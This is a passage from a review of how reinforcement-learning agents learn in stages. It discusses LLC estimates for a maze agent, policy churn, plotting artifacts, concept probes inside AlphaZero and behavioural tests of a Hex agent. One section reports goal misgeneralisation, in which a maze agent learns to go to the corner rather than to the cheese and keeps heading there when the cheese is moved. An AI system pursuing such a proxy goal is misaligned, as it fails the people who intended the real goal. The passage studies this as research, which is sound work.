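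Elliott and colleagues compared how the LLC estimate changed with regret at the two transitions, using the 23 runs that had all three phases, and rejected a linear relation (p ≈ 0.0001). Under a linear relation, the LLC would rise by the same amount per unit of regret at both transitions. The estimate could still merely reflect regret through a curved relation, because a better policy has more reward to lose when noise disturbs it. The overall size of the weights, a simpler candidate for a complexity measure, grew steadily through training without any steps.

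In every run, the LLC estimate then fell gradually during the second half of the cheese phase, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Two checkpoints that play alike can therefore have different LLCs, so a change in the LLC does not by itself indicate a new phase of behaviour. Elliott and colleagues think that training was settling into simpler ways of representing the same policy. This agrees with the free-energy formula, which favours the lower LLC when regret is equal.

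Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the corner and cheese policies are both optimal. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope at the transition to the cheese phase. The transition may therefore reorganise how the network handles levels it had already mastered, as well as changing the agent's response to unfamiliar ones. However, these estimates varied much more, both within and between runs.

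### An agent that learns the corner instead of the cheese

With α = 0, the cheese is in the corner in every training level, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward. In the free-energy formula, the two rules therefore differ only in their LLCs, however much training data there is. The agent learns to go to the corner, and it still goes there when the cheese is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed this simple case of goal misgeneralisation in the original version of the environment, which has inner walls.

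Adding a few informative levels may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if the cheese is away from the corner, and they varied how far away it could be during training. Whatever that distance, agents trained on randomly drawn levels earned little reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They also tried methods in which an adversary selects the training levels. The agent then saw distinguishing levels more often, which in some cases reduced the problem.

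Elliott and colleagues used far more generous mixtures, and their agents usually did learn to seek the cheese, but only after a long time in the corner phase. They note that stopping one of their training runs at update 2,000 would have produced an agent that heads for the corner. Its training reward would already have been well above that of a random policy. At α = 1, where every square is equally likely to hold the cheese, the up-or-left and corner phases do not appear. The agent's intermediate stages therefore depend on a shortcut that the experimenters put into the training levels.

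### Policy churn during a plateau

Unlike the maze agent, which keeps to one kind of behaviour for hundreds of updates, some agents change a great deal from one update to the next while their score hardly moves. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that estimate the value of every action and usually take the *greedy* one, which has the highest estimate. They measured how often the greedy action changed between successive versions of a network on 15 Atari video games. A single update changed it in about 9% of states in DoubleDQN, a standard agent of this type, and in about 6% in R2D2, a larger agent with memory. At a rate of 10%, ten million updates would change the greedy action in an average state a million times. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the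 median guess was 1,000.

Much of this *policy churn* brings no improvement. After the score levelled off, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where play was arguably optimal. Churn persisted when Schaul and colleagues held the training data fixed and when they trained on actual returns instead of the network's own changing estimates. It fell sharply when they restricted learning to a linear function. They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can affect every state.

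The score can stay level because many of the changes don't affect the outcome. Going up and then left leads to the same square as going left and then up. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies that have the same value in every state a *null space*. This set is very large in the cheese maze because two moves are optimal whenever the mouse and the cheese are in different rows and columns, which is true of 12,100 of the 14,520 states (83%). An agent in the cheese phase could switch its preferred move in all of these states without losing any reward. The phase detector would not register the change, because the region for the cheese phase includes every mix of the two moves. During a stable phase, the policy therefore stays within a set of similar policies but may change a lot within that set.

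Nobody has established how much the maze agent churns, but there are two reasons to expect less churn than in DoubleDQN. First, the maze agent learns probabilities directly, so a shift from 51% up and 49% left to 49% up and 51% left changes its most likely move but barely changes its behaviour. Second, each of its updates draws on 9,600 parallel games, compared with 32 single moves for DoubleDQN, so its updates are much less noisy. Schaul and colleagues also guessed that agents with explicit policies would churn less, although a preliminary result suggested that some of them churn a lot. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the idea of churn to policy networks, defining it as unexpected changes in the network's output for states outside the latest training batch. It describes how churn in the value estimates and churn in the policy contribute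 to each other.

Churn can also help an agent learn, because it leads the agent to try different actions. DoubleDQN learned well on many games without any deliberately random moves after the first 2% of training. Performance collapsed in most games when Schaul and colleagues also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by letting an older, rarely updated copy of the network choose the moves. Churn during a plateau may therefore supply some of the experience that the agent needs to leave it.

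### Apparent phases that come from the measurement

Some apparent phases come from the way researchers plot or sample a training run. Suppose that performance after t updates is 1 − e^(−t/1000), which rises fastest at the start and then keeps slowing. A logarithmic time axis gives the same width to updates 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. This stretches out the early updates, so the curve looks nearly flat until about update 100, where performance is 0.10. It then climbs steeply to 0.95 at update 3,000 and flattens again.

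Elliott and colleagues space their checkpoints logarithmically, so the number of checkpoints in a phase does not measure its duration. Their main plateaus are not an artifact of this spacing, because the formula for entering the corner phase is expressed in actual updates and gives about a thousand at the setting they studied most. They compute regret exactly from all the states, which removes any error from sampling too few games.

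In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, independent researcher Norton (2026) tracked three Atari Pong agents whose image-processing layers kept their random initial weights. The number of active neurons in the next layer settled within 15 to 30 million steps, and the score became positive 35 to 105 million steps after that. How clearly training separates into an early phase in which the representation forms and a later one in which play improves depends on the chosen score threshold. The delay is roughly 185 to 595 million steps if the agent has to score +15 instead of 0, and at most 5 million if it only has to rise above the lowest possible score.

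Norton also switched off the active neurons at every checkpoint, and the agents always scored −21, the lowest possible score in Pong. Norton takes this as evidence that the agents depended on these neurons from the earliest checkpoint, at 5 million steps. But two of the three agents already scored −21 at that checkpoint with every neuron switched on, so switching neurons off could not have lowered their scores.

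Wide gaps between checkpoints make it hard to tell how sudden a change is. In Norton's table, one agent scores −5.3 at 30 million steps and +12.6 at 50 million, but the rise might have taken the whole interval or a small part of it. Because of churn, two distant checkpoints may also choose different moves in many states even if no new phase has begun. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints as well would show how much difference to expect from churn alone.

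Evaluating an agent on too few games can also distort the learning curve. For one Pong agent, Norton measured an average score of +2.8 over 30 games and +11.5 over 100. An error that large at a single checkpoint could be mistaken for a setback or a breakthrough.

Norton describes a case from Breakout that involves several of these problems. The *participation ratio* is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. In one agent, evaluated at 17 checkpoints with 30 games each, it rose from about 3.5 at 10 million steps to about 9 at 168 million, then fell to about 4 by 2 billion. One could easily read this rise and fall as a phase of expansion followed by one of compression.

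Norton declined to present it as a main finding. In a second agent the ratio stayed between 2.9 and 4.2 throughout, with no hump. The late fall also depended on Norton's use of *sticky actions* in the evaluation games, meaning that the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The last checkpoint had a ratio of 3.6 with sticky actions and 8.9 without them, so most of the decline disappears when they are removed.

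Norton adds that the hump weakens with 100 games per checkpoint, but there is little support for this, since the value still peaks at 9.4 and ends at 3.6. The paper is also inconsistent about the 30-game value at the last checkpoint, giving about 4 in one place and 9.6 in another. The second agent and the change of conditions are better reasons for doubt.

More seeds would help show whether a phase recurs across runs or happened by chance in one, but averaging their curves can hide real phases, because jumps at different times blur into a gradual rise. Elliott and colleagues plotted all 25 of their runs separately, and 23 showed all three phases. They had chosen the setting for these runs because it gave the highest proportion of runs with two transitions, so the result does not indicate how common staged learning is at other settings.

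### From a small grid to large agents

Large game agents lack several features that made the maze agent's phases easy to see. The maze has no opponent, each move always has the same result, and the experimenters could write down the optimal policy and the likely shortcuts before looking for them. Nobody can list all the states of chess or describe every policy a chess network might pass through as it learns to play well.

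The maze agent also trains on an unusually complete sample of starting states, with about two games per update for every three possible states. A large agent trains on a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so its updates are probably noisier and its early policies may depend more on which games it happened to play. Even for the maze agent, the measurements are slow. Estimating the LLC for 18 checkpoints of one run takes about 90 hours on a graphics card, about thirty times as long as training the agent.

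Large agents might learn in stages without any plateau in their overall score. A chess network learns many skills, and if it learns each one suddenly but at a different time, its playing strength can rise smoothly. To find these sudden gains, researchers have to measure the skills separately, which means deciding in advance which ones to look for.

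## Chess concepts inside AlphaZero over the course of training

Chess players have names for many of the skills of their game, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used those names in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* to measure the skills separately. They chose well over a hundred concepts in advance and tested how easily a simple model could read each one from AlphaZero's network at many points in training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it could not have learned the concepts by copying people. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. The study was done because, according to the 2021 preprint, people could understand faithful explanations of strong networks' decisions only to a limited extent if those networks represented nothing resembling human concepts.

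### How the probes work

The network has 20 consecutive blocks, each of which adds a computed change to the activations it receives. After the last block, two small output stages compute the move probabilities and the value estimate. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, slightly longer than the original AlphaZero, and each step used 4,096 positions from the latest million self-play positions. They then studied the network without its search.

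McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The bishop-pair concept returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a score. Many of the scores come from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, which evaluated positions using hand-written formulas for features such as material, mobility and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves.

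The researchers took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, computed each concept's value for the remaining positions and recorded the network's activations. For concepts with continuous values, they used 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positions so half had the concept. Some concepts are rare, so this left between 50,363 and 100,000 positions for training.

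Each probe is the solution of

w* = argmin_w L(g_w(z_d), c(z₀)) + λ|w|

Here z₀ is the network's input position, c(z₀) is the correct value of the concept, and z_d is the activations after block d. The probe's prediction g_w(z_d) is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, σ turns this sum into a probability. L is the squared error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on |w|, the total size of the probe's weights. This penalty pushes many weights to zero, so the probe uses only a limited number of activations. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, block and checkpoint, and left the network unchanged.

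They scored the probes for continuous concepts by r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. If the standard deviation is 2 pawns for the concept's values and 1 pawn for the probe's errors, r² is 1 − 1²/2² = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. An accuracy of 85% then becomes a score of 0.70.

A high probe score means little without a comparison, because a probe can read some concepts directly from the input. For example, the input marks each pawn's square with a 1, so the difference in pawns is a weighted sum of the input, and a probe on the raw board can read it perfectly. Whether a player can capture the enemy queen is harder to read from the board because it depends on combinations of pieces and empty squares. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw board and on the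 untrained network, since even random layers can make some information easier to read. As a further check, they trained probes to predict random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

For each concept, they made a *what–when–where plot*, which shows the probe's score at every block and checkpoint. The board fully determines every concept, so the network cannot add information about these concepts. A rising score means the network has rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

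McGrath and colleagues divided the data by position rather than by game, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and the test set. This may raise the scores a little for features that change slowly, such as pawn structure. It would also raise the scores for the raw board and the untrained network, so it is unlikely to explain how they differ from the trained network.

### When and where concepts appear

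For many concepts, the probes scored poorly at every block until about step 32,000, or 3.2% of the way through training. After that, scores rose steeply across the early blocks and usually levelled off by block 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network does the computation relevant to these concepts in the first half of its blocks, and that the later blocks either select a move or compute features that are not on the researchers' list of concepts.

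Some concepts may have emerged slightly earlier than the probes indicate. All the probe positions came from human games, but a network at an early checkpoint had trained mainly on games between very weak players. It might represent a concept better in positions like those it had trained on than in a grandmaster's middlegame.

Several concepts depart from the common pattern. The score for detecting a threat of checkmate in one move keeps rising throughout the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) says the plots show the bishop pair most clearly very late in training. Two other concepts become harder to read as AlphaZero improves. The match with Stockfish's formula for threats rises and then falls, and Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later blocks after about 100,000 steps.

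The score may fall because AlphaZero developed a better assessment of threats than Stockfish's formula, because it stored the same assessment in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or because later blocks discarded information that was no longer useful. AlphaZero's games provide some evidence that it assesses material differently. Doggers points out in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already described AlphaZero's unusual treatment of material imbalance in their book *Game Changer*.

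McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst errors of the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the fully trained network. They took the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 in total. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore an unfinished exchange because the engine keeps searching until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to estimate how the exchange will end.

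McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence of a minimal form of look-ahead, but the network would give the same results on the 12 positions if it had learned only that an attacked queen is usually bad for its side.

The researchers repeated the probing on a network trained from a different random seed to see whether the pattern depended on one training run. Team member Nenad Tomašev told Doggers that the runs agreed to some extent, but that the progression sometimes looked a little different.

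Outsiders could not verify the results on AlphaZero because its network is not public. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, therefore repeated the procedure on a Leela network with almost the same design. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts and a set of random labels. The network learned to represent being in check first, and threats to either queen soon afterwards. Concepts involving pawns were clearest in earlier layers.

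Hammersborg and Strümke found a "striking similarity" between their plots and the AlphaZero plots for every concept. They compared the plots without a numerical measure and could not match their checkpoints to particular AlphaZero training steps. Their result therefore supports the general shape of the plots more than the specific timing of 32,000 steps.

### Which concepts matter to the value estimate

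To relate the concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model, which predicts AlphaZero's value estimate v directly from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. In the first version, the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fitted weight were 0.1 for a pawn and 0.9 for a queen. An extra pawn would then give a predicted value of about 0.10 and an extra queen about 0.72. Dividing the queen's weight by the pawn's would make a queen worth nine pawns. The conventional values are nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop or knight. After 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero's piece values had come close to these.

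The second version used six Stockfish scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. McGrath and colleagues fitted it to three training runs.

| Training step | Weights in the prediction of AlphaZero's value estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | No concept has a weight significantly different from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space are the first to differ from zero |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to differ from zero |
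| 32,000 onwards | These three grow substantially, while imbalance gets a very small weight and soon loses it |

The weight of material in AlphaZero's evaluation of positions rose early in training, then levelled off and eventually declined while mobility and king safety became more important. McGrath and colleagues say that AlphaZero acquired most of its knowledge of material between training steps 10,000 and 30,000.

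Material appears early in training, whereas many probes show little before step 32,000. One likely reason is that piece counts are a weighted sum of the input, so the network can use them without first building complicated features. Extra pieces probably also help even weak players win, so the results of early games contain evidence of their value. King safety depends on the relative positions of many pieces, and it is hard to learn from games in which neither side can conduct an attack.

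The weights show which concepts correlate with the value estimate, but not that the network computes those concepts. McGrath and colleagues calculated the six scores from the board rather than the activations, so a network that used another feature closely related to mobility would produce a similar weight for mobility. The concepts also overlap, since a threat to win a queen is partly a matter of material, so a regression may divide the weight between them misleadingly.

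The six scores also cannot capture everything in AlphaZero's estimate. The formula gives the same value to any two positions with the same scores, but AlphaZero may rate one much higher. The order of the weights helps show when AlphaZero's judgement came to resemble each part of Stockfish's, but not how much of that judgement has no counterpart in Stockfish.

### Openings in training and in human history

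The opening moves provide evidence that does not depend on probes. At each checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues recorded the network's probabilities for White's first move and compared them with the moves in human games since the fifteenth century. They measured the spread by its *entropy*, which is highest when all moves are equally likely. The table's last column converts each entropy into the number of equally likely moves that would produce it.

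| | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them down. Human players began almost exclusively with 1. e4, which advances White's king's pawn two squares, and gradually accepted alternatives. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the human record contains the collective play of fairly expert players but not their play as beginners, while AlphaZero's follows a single player from random play onward. They also advise against reading much into AlphaZero's final preference for 1. d4, the queen's pawn, because its self-play games were quick and included deliberate randomness.

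AlphaZero's opening preferences changed suddenly early in training. For the first 25,000 steps, the network's move probabilities stayed roughly uniform. It then adopted 1. e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Black's four most popular replies to 1. e4 together started with 20% of the probability, because all 20 possible moves were about equally likely, and had 80% by step 60,000. After 1. e4 e5, the network briefly favoured both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 for White, but soon dropped 2. d4. It then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps. The published plot of first moves has a logarithmic time axis, but the durations given here are in actual steps, so the axis does not explain the sudden change.

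McGrath and colleagues compare this burst with "phase transition"-like changes that others had reported in language models. They suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts, particularly material and mobility.

The way AlphaZero learns from its search makes this plausible. While the network's value estimates contain little information, the search mostly follows the move probabilities the network already gives, so the network learns little from it. Once the value estimates distinguish cramped positions from free ones, the search can favour moves that lead to free positions, and the network can learn to imitate those choices. However, the games in the training data were also improving quickly at that time, which could have produced both the concepts and the openings. Separating the two explanations would require delaying one of the concepts and checking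 whether the openings were delayed too.

Different training runs can also end up with different opening policies. In the Ruy Lopez (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5), many experts now consider 3…a6 and 3…Nf6, the Berlin Defence, equally good replies for Black. Of four AlphaZero runs, two gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, and the other two gave 3…a6 probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%.

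No run divided its probability evenly. This could come from the same feedback between network and search. If two moves are equally good and the network happens to favour one, the search visits that move more often, and the network then learns to favour it more strongly. A strong preference in a fast policy is therefore weak evidence that the preferred move is better, and someone studying a single run could mistake a chance result of training for a fact about chess.

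### Kramnik's assessment of the games

Kramnik studied games between checkpoints from a single run before he saw the other results. McGrath and colleagues generated 100 games for each of three pairings.

| Checkpoints | Results for the later one | What Kramnik saw |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses it in exchanges, while the later one has a solid grasp of it |
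| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version understands king safety better, and the earlier one overestimates its own attacks |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version knows better which attacks will succeed, so it can accept a sacrifice, defend and win |

The printed results for the last pairing add up to only 80 of the 100 games, so at least one number is wrong. The later version is still stronger, since it won at least 52 games.

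Kramnik's account agrees with the value regression, in which material comes first and king safety later. His judgement is useful because he did not have to choose from a list of formulas and had not seen the regression result. But he is one expert describing one run, and an expert who expects players to learn material before king safety may notice those themes more readily. He also thought the later version, at 64,000 steps, was somewhat stronger in every respect, so the stages describe the most visible improvements, and other skills may also have improved.

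He also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Doggers reports that the researchers tested this by generating self-play games from a positional group of openings, which included the Berlin Defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined, and a tactical group, which included the Najdorf and the King's Indian. They described the results as circumstantial support and said that the order in which AlphaZero acquires skills needs more study.

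### Information that the network may not use

McGrath and colleagues say that concept methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. They chose not to use existing causal methods because these required assuming a causal diagram that might misrepresent the network's real mechanism.

*Imbalance*, Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, is probably an example of information that the network holds but does not use directly. A probe can read it from the early blocks but not from the last one, and it has almost no weight in the value regression. Someone who had probed only the early blocks might have concluded that AlphaZero judges positions partly by imbalance.

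Researchers can look for stronger evidence by examining an agent's play, as a concurrent study of a Hex agent did, or by changing its activations, as others later did with a Sokoban agent. Hammersborg and Strümke tried to guarantee that they had found the information a network uses. They trained a copy of a chess network to reproduce the original's move probabilities. A masking module in front of the copy learned to remove as much of the position as possible, and whatever it removed could not affect the copy's move.

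The masks were hard to interpret, however. In a puzzle with a checkmate in one move, the module assigned little importance to the king that was about to be mated. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the copy inferred the king's position from the rook beside it, since the two often stand together on those squares. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. They concede that the module may lead the network to disguise information instead of doing without it. The guarantee also applies only to the copy, which could work differently from the original.

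Litman used a different method on Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players at a rating supplied as input. Litman raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights, and removed each of its 128 *attention heads*, components that combine information from different squares, one at a time. For each move, Litman averaged the depth of the heads whose removal changed the move's score, giving more weight to heads with larger effects.

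For knight forks that attack the king and queen, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper in an eight-layer network. It also moved deeper for every other kind of move, even for blunders that became less probable as the rating rose. Litman measures causal effects, so the result does not share the main weakness of probes, but it covers only attention heads and does not track changes over the course of training. It does suggest caution in reading what–when–where plots, because a computation may not have one fixed location, even in a network whose weights never change.

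### Concepts that nobody has named

A probe can only find a concept that the researcher has already defined, and it finds only the particular formula used to define it. Stockfish's king-safety score, for example, is a programmer's simplified version of what players mean by king safety. A poor match might be due to that simplification, and a good match does not show that AlphaZero has the players' concept.

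The list of concepts seems incomplete, because most scores level off or fall in the second half of the network, where the blocks presumably still do something useful. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts mainly describe the earlier layers and that understanding the later layers requires new methods. As a first step, they used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates the activations by adding together non-negative amounts of a small number of patterns. Each pattern is a group of activations that tend to be high together, and a researcher can try to name it by looking at the squares and positions where it is strongest. They could interpret several patterns, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

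In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from a similar decline. They studied an 18-layer network with 270 million parameters that plays without search and was trained to predict moves and evaluations, not through self-play. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six concepts, including centre control and knight outposts (well-protected squares in enemy territory). Accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers but usually between 50% and 65% at layer 15; guessing would give 50%. They describe the deeper representations as "alien" and see a conflict between playing well and thinking in human terms.

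The decline doesn't require such a conflict. A network has to end with a choice of move, and it can discard information about the pawn structure after using it. Lomasov and colleagues also studied only one fully trained network, so they could compare its layers but could not show whether it became less human as it improved. McGrath and colleagues followed a network through training and found that most of the concepts they studied became easier to read, though threats and material were among the exceptions. In a Leela network, Sandmann and colleagues found that preferences for Stockfish's concepts fluctuated in the early layers and settled between layers 6 and 10, which does not look like a steady drift away from those concepts.

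Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces, to test whether the network had learned general principles or familiar arrangements. Strong players selected 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions. For example, one type of probe's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

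Lomasov and colleagues summarise the loss in accuracy as 10–20% and attribute it to memorised patterns. In their results, across six concepts and three types of probe, accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, and only 4 of the 18 falls reached 10 points. The probes could also have caused the falls, because a probe trained on standard positions may rely on arrangements that are common there, even if the network represents the concept more generally. Training probes on Chess960 alone does not settle whether the network or the probes are responsible, because 240 positions are very few for a probe that can draw on 1,024 activations. The result does show that a probe's accuracy depends on the kind of position. This matters for AlphaZero too, because McGrath and colleagues tested it only on positions from human games.

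Chess suits this method unusually well because programmers had spent decades turning its concepts into formulas. The Alignment Forum post *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* welcomes the study but raises the concern that the method will be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write the concepts as code. Even in chess, AlphaZero seemed to Kramnik to find meaning in some patterns that make little sense to people, and he told Doggers that human players might be missing something important. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, later searched the network for such patterns without naming them first.

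## Tests of play at successive points in training

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a concept by giving it a position that it can win only by using that concept, and seeing what it plays. Repeating this *behavioural test* on every checkpoint shows when the agent starts to act on the concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined such tests with probes to study an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a nine-by-nine board.

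The researcher Andy Jones had trained the agent, which has an eight-layer network and runs 64 simulations per move. As Black, the side that moves first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Black can always win with perfect play, so the agent must have made a losing mistake in every game it lost.

### How to build a test

Hex players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and the stones never move. The simplest concept in the study is the *bridge*, in which two black stones do not touch but both touch the same two empty cells. If White plays in one of these cells, Black connects the stones by playing in the other. Black can therefore treat the stones as connected and play elsewhere.

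To test this, Lovering and colleagues placed a bridge at a random spot on an empty board. They added black stones from the bridge to Black's two edges, leaving the bridge as the only gap in a winning chain. They also extended White's stones up to the gap, so that White would win if Black failed to close it. Finally, they added the few random stones needed to make the position legal. White then plays A, and Black has to reply at B to win.

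They built 100 such boards for each of seven concepts and recorded how often each checkpoint passed, both with its search and with the policy network alone. For two other concepts, which concern cells to avoid, they let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it filled those cells.

| Type | Concepts | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Keep separated stones connected when the opponent intrudes |
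| Edge | Edge template | Keep a stone connected to the edge of the board |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | Block an attacker's advance move by move, or use a stone already in the advance's path to break through |
| Negative | Dead cells, captured cells | Leave alone cells that cannot affect the result, or that one player already effectively owns |

### Probes and shuffled boards

Lovering and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer to detect each concept, using 2,500 artificial boards per concept. Boards without the concept had the same kinds of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered at random.

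As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained a second set of probes on the results. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, but cells that used to touch may be far apart, so the pattern has no meaning in Hex. The difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes is the concept's *selectivity*. If a probe is right on 90% of the real boards and 65% of the shuffled ones, its selectivity is 25 percentage points. This network starts with no information about which cells touch, so before training it should treat both kinds of board alike. Selectivity is therefore a better measure than raw accuracy of what the network has learned about Hex.

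By the end of training, selectivity was high for concepts whose use would win the game at once, and slightly lower for the same patterns when they were not yet connected to the edges. Probes detected the connected patterns best in the last layers and the unconnected ones best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a connected pattern takes more layers to recognise because it involves more of the board, or that the network keeps information close to its output when the next move depends on it. They tested neither explanation. The two ladder concepts had low selectivity because probes easily detected them even on shuffled boards.

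### When the agent starts to pass

The agent's test results began to improve about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all seven positive concepts to win. Simple and complicated concepts developed over the same period, in no obvious order. The checkpoints are about 5% of training apart, however, so the study could not detect an order within a shorter interval. In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero's value estimate came to reflect material well before king safety.

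For the bridge, the agent became able to act on the concept about 60% of the way through training, but its score for the right move started rising earlier. Lovering and colleagues measured this rise by counting the positions where the right move scored at least one standard deviation above the average of all moves. They describe the early rise as a sign of "pre-conceptual" information that later develops into a usable concept.

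The early rise may partly reflect an easier criterion. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of moves score more than one standard deviation above average, which is roughly ten moves on a board with 60 empty cells. To pass the test, the right move has to score higher than all the others. If its score rises steadily, it will meet the easier criterion first, even if the network learns nothing new in between.

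Lovering and colleagues considered whether the early information was the layout of the board. For each cell, they checked which other cells had the most similar weights into the first layer. By the fifteenth of twenty checkpoints, these were almost always the cell's true neighbours. But the match started to improve only about halfway through training, after the first gains in the behavioural tests, so it cannot explain the earlier rise. A general tendency to play near existing stones might explain it, since the right move in these tests is always beside several of them, but nobody has tested this.

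### How search results reach the fast policy

With search, the agent passed the tests at earlier checkpoints than its policy network did alone. Test results also began to improve before probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept first and that the network learns it later by imitating the search.

The earlier three-move example shows how the lag arises. The network assigned 0.50 to move A and 0.30 to move B, while the search assigned 0.15 to A and 0.80 to B. If B is the only winning move, the agent passes the test with search and fails without it. Once training has moved the network's figures a quarter of the way towards the search's, they are 0.41 for A and 0.43 for B, and the agent also passes without search. For a single position, this could take very little training. The lag is longer for a concept because self-play has to produce enough positions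 that contain it, and the network has to learn what those positions have in common.

The network must also contribute to the discovery. The agent uses the same search procedure with the same number of simulations at every checkpoint, so the search results can improve only if the network guiding the search improves. A small increase in the right move's probability may be enough for the search to visit it. Because the game is nearly over in these tests, a simulation can then soon reach the end and return the actual result instead of the network's estimate. The early rise in the right move's score fits this explanation. Lovering and colleagues point out that better value estimates could also help the search.

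The order of tests and probes is less certain than the order of search and policy. Lovering and colleagues date the first gain to the checkpoint where a measure is 5% above its starting value. A pass rate and a probe's accuracy start from different levels and can rise by different amounts, so a different threshold might change the order. They did not change the network's activations to test whether errors in representing a concept lead to errors in play.

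The policy network may never catch up completely. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), the researchers replayed AlphaZero's games with moves sampled directly from the policy network. They found that AlphaZero needs search to explore a large game efficiently, but that the search also keeps the network from learning a general rule connecting positions to moves. The narrow range of positions in search-guided games may be one reason.

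Search can also do worse than the network that guides it. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a chess puzzle in which a trained AlphaZero network favoured the correct knight capture and correctly judged that it would lead to a draw. But the network wrongly estimated that other moves would win, and after searching, AlphaZero rated every move as equally likely to lose. This is one puzzle from a set chosen to be difficult, so it does not show how often this happens.

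### AlphaZero and people learning the same game

In *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied how the parts of an AlphaZero agent contribute to its strength as it learns a four-in-a-row game. Cognitive scientists had already modelled how people play this kind of game, which is simple enough to analyse but still requires planning. Zheng and colleagues tracked the quality of the agent's value function and of its policy, the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over moves) and the agent's planning depth (how many moves ahead it looks).

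During training, the agents planned more deeply and their value functions improved, as earlier modelling had found in people. Both changes made the agents stronger, but policy quality contributed most. Planning depth contributed less late in training than it had earlier.

Zheng and colleagues found that planning became deeper because the policy's entropy fell. In a simplified case, a search that spreads 800 simulations evenly over ten plausible moves at every turn can cover about three moves in sequence, because 10³ is 1,000. With three plausible moves at every turn, it can cover about six, because 3⁶ is 729. An agent whose fast policy rules out more moves can therefore look further ahead without running more simulations.

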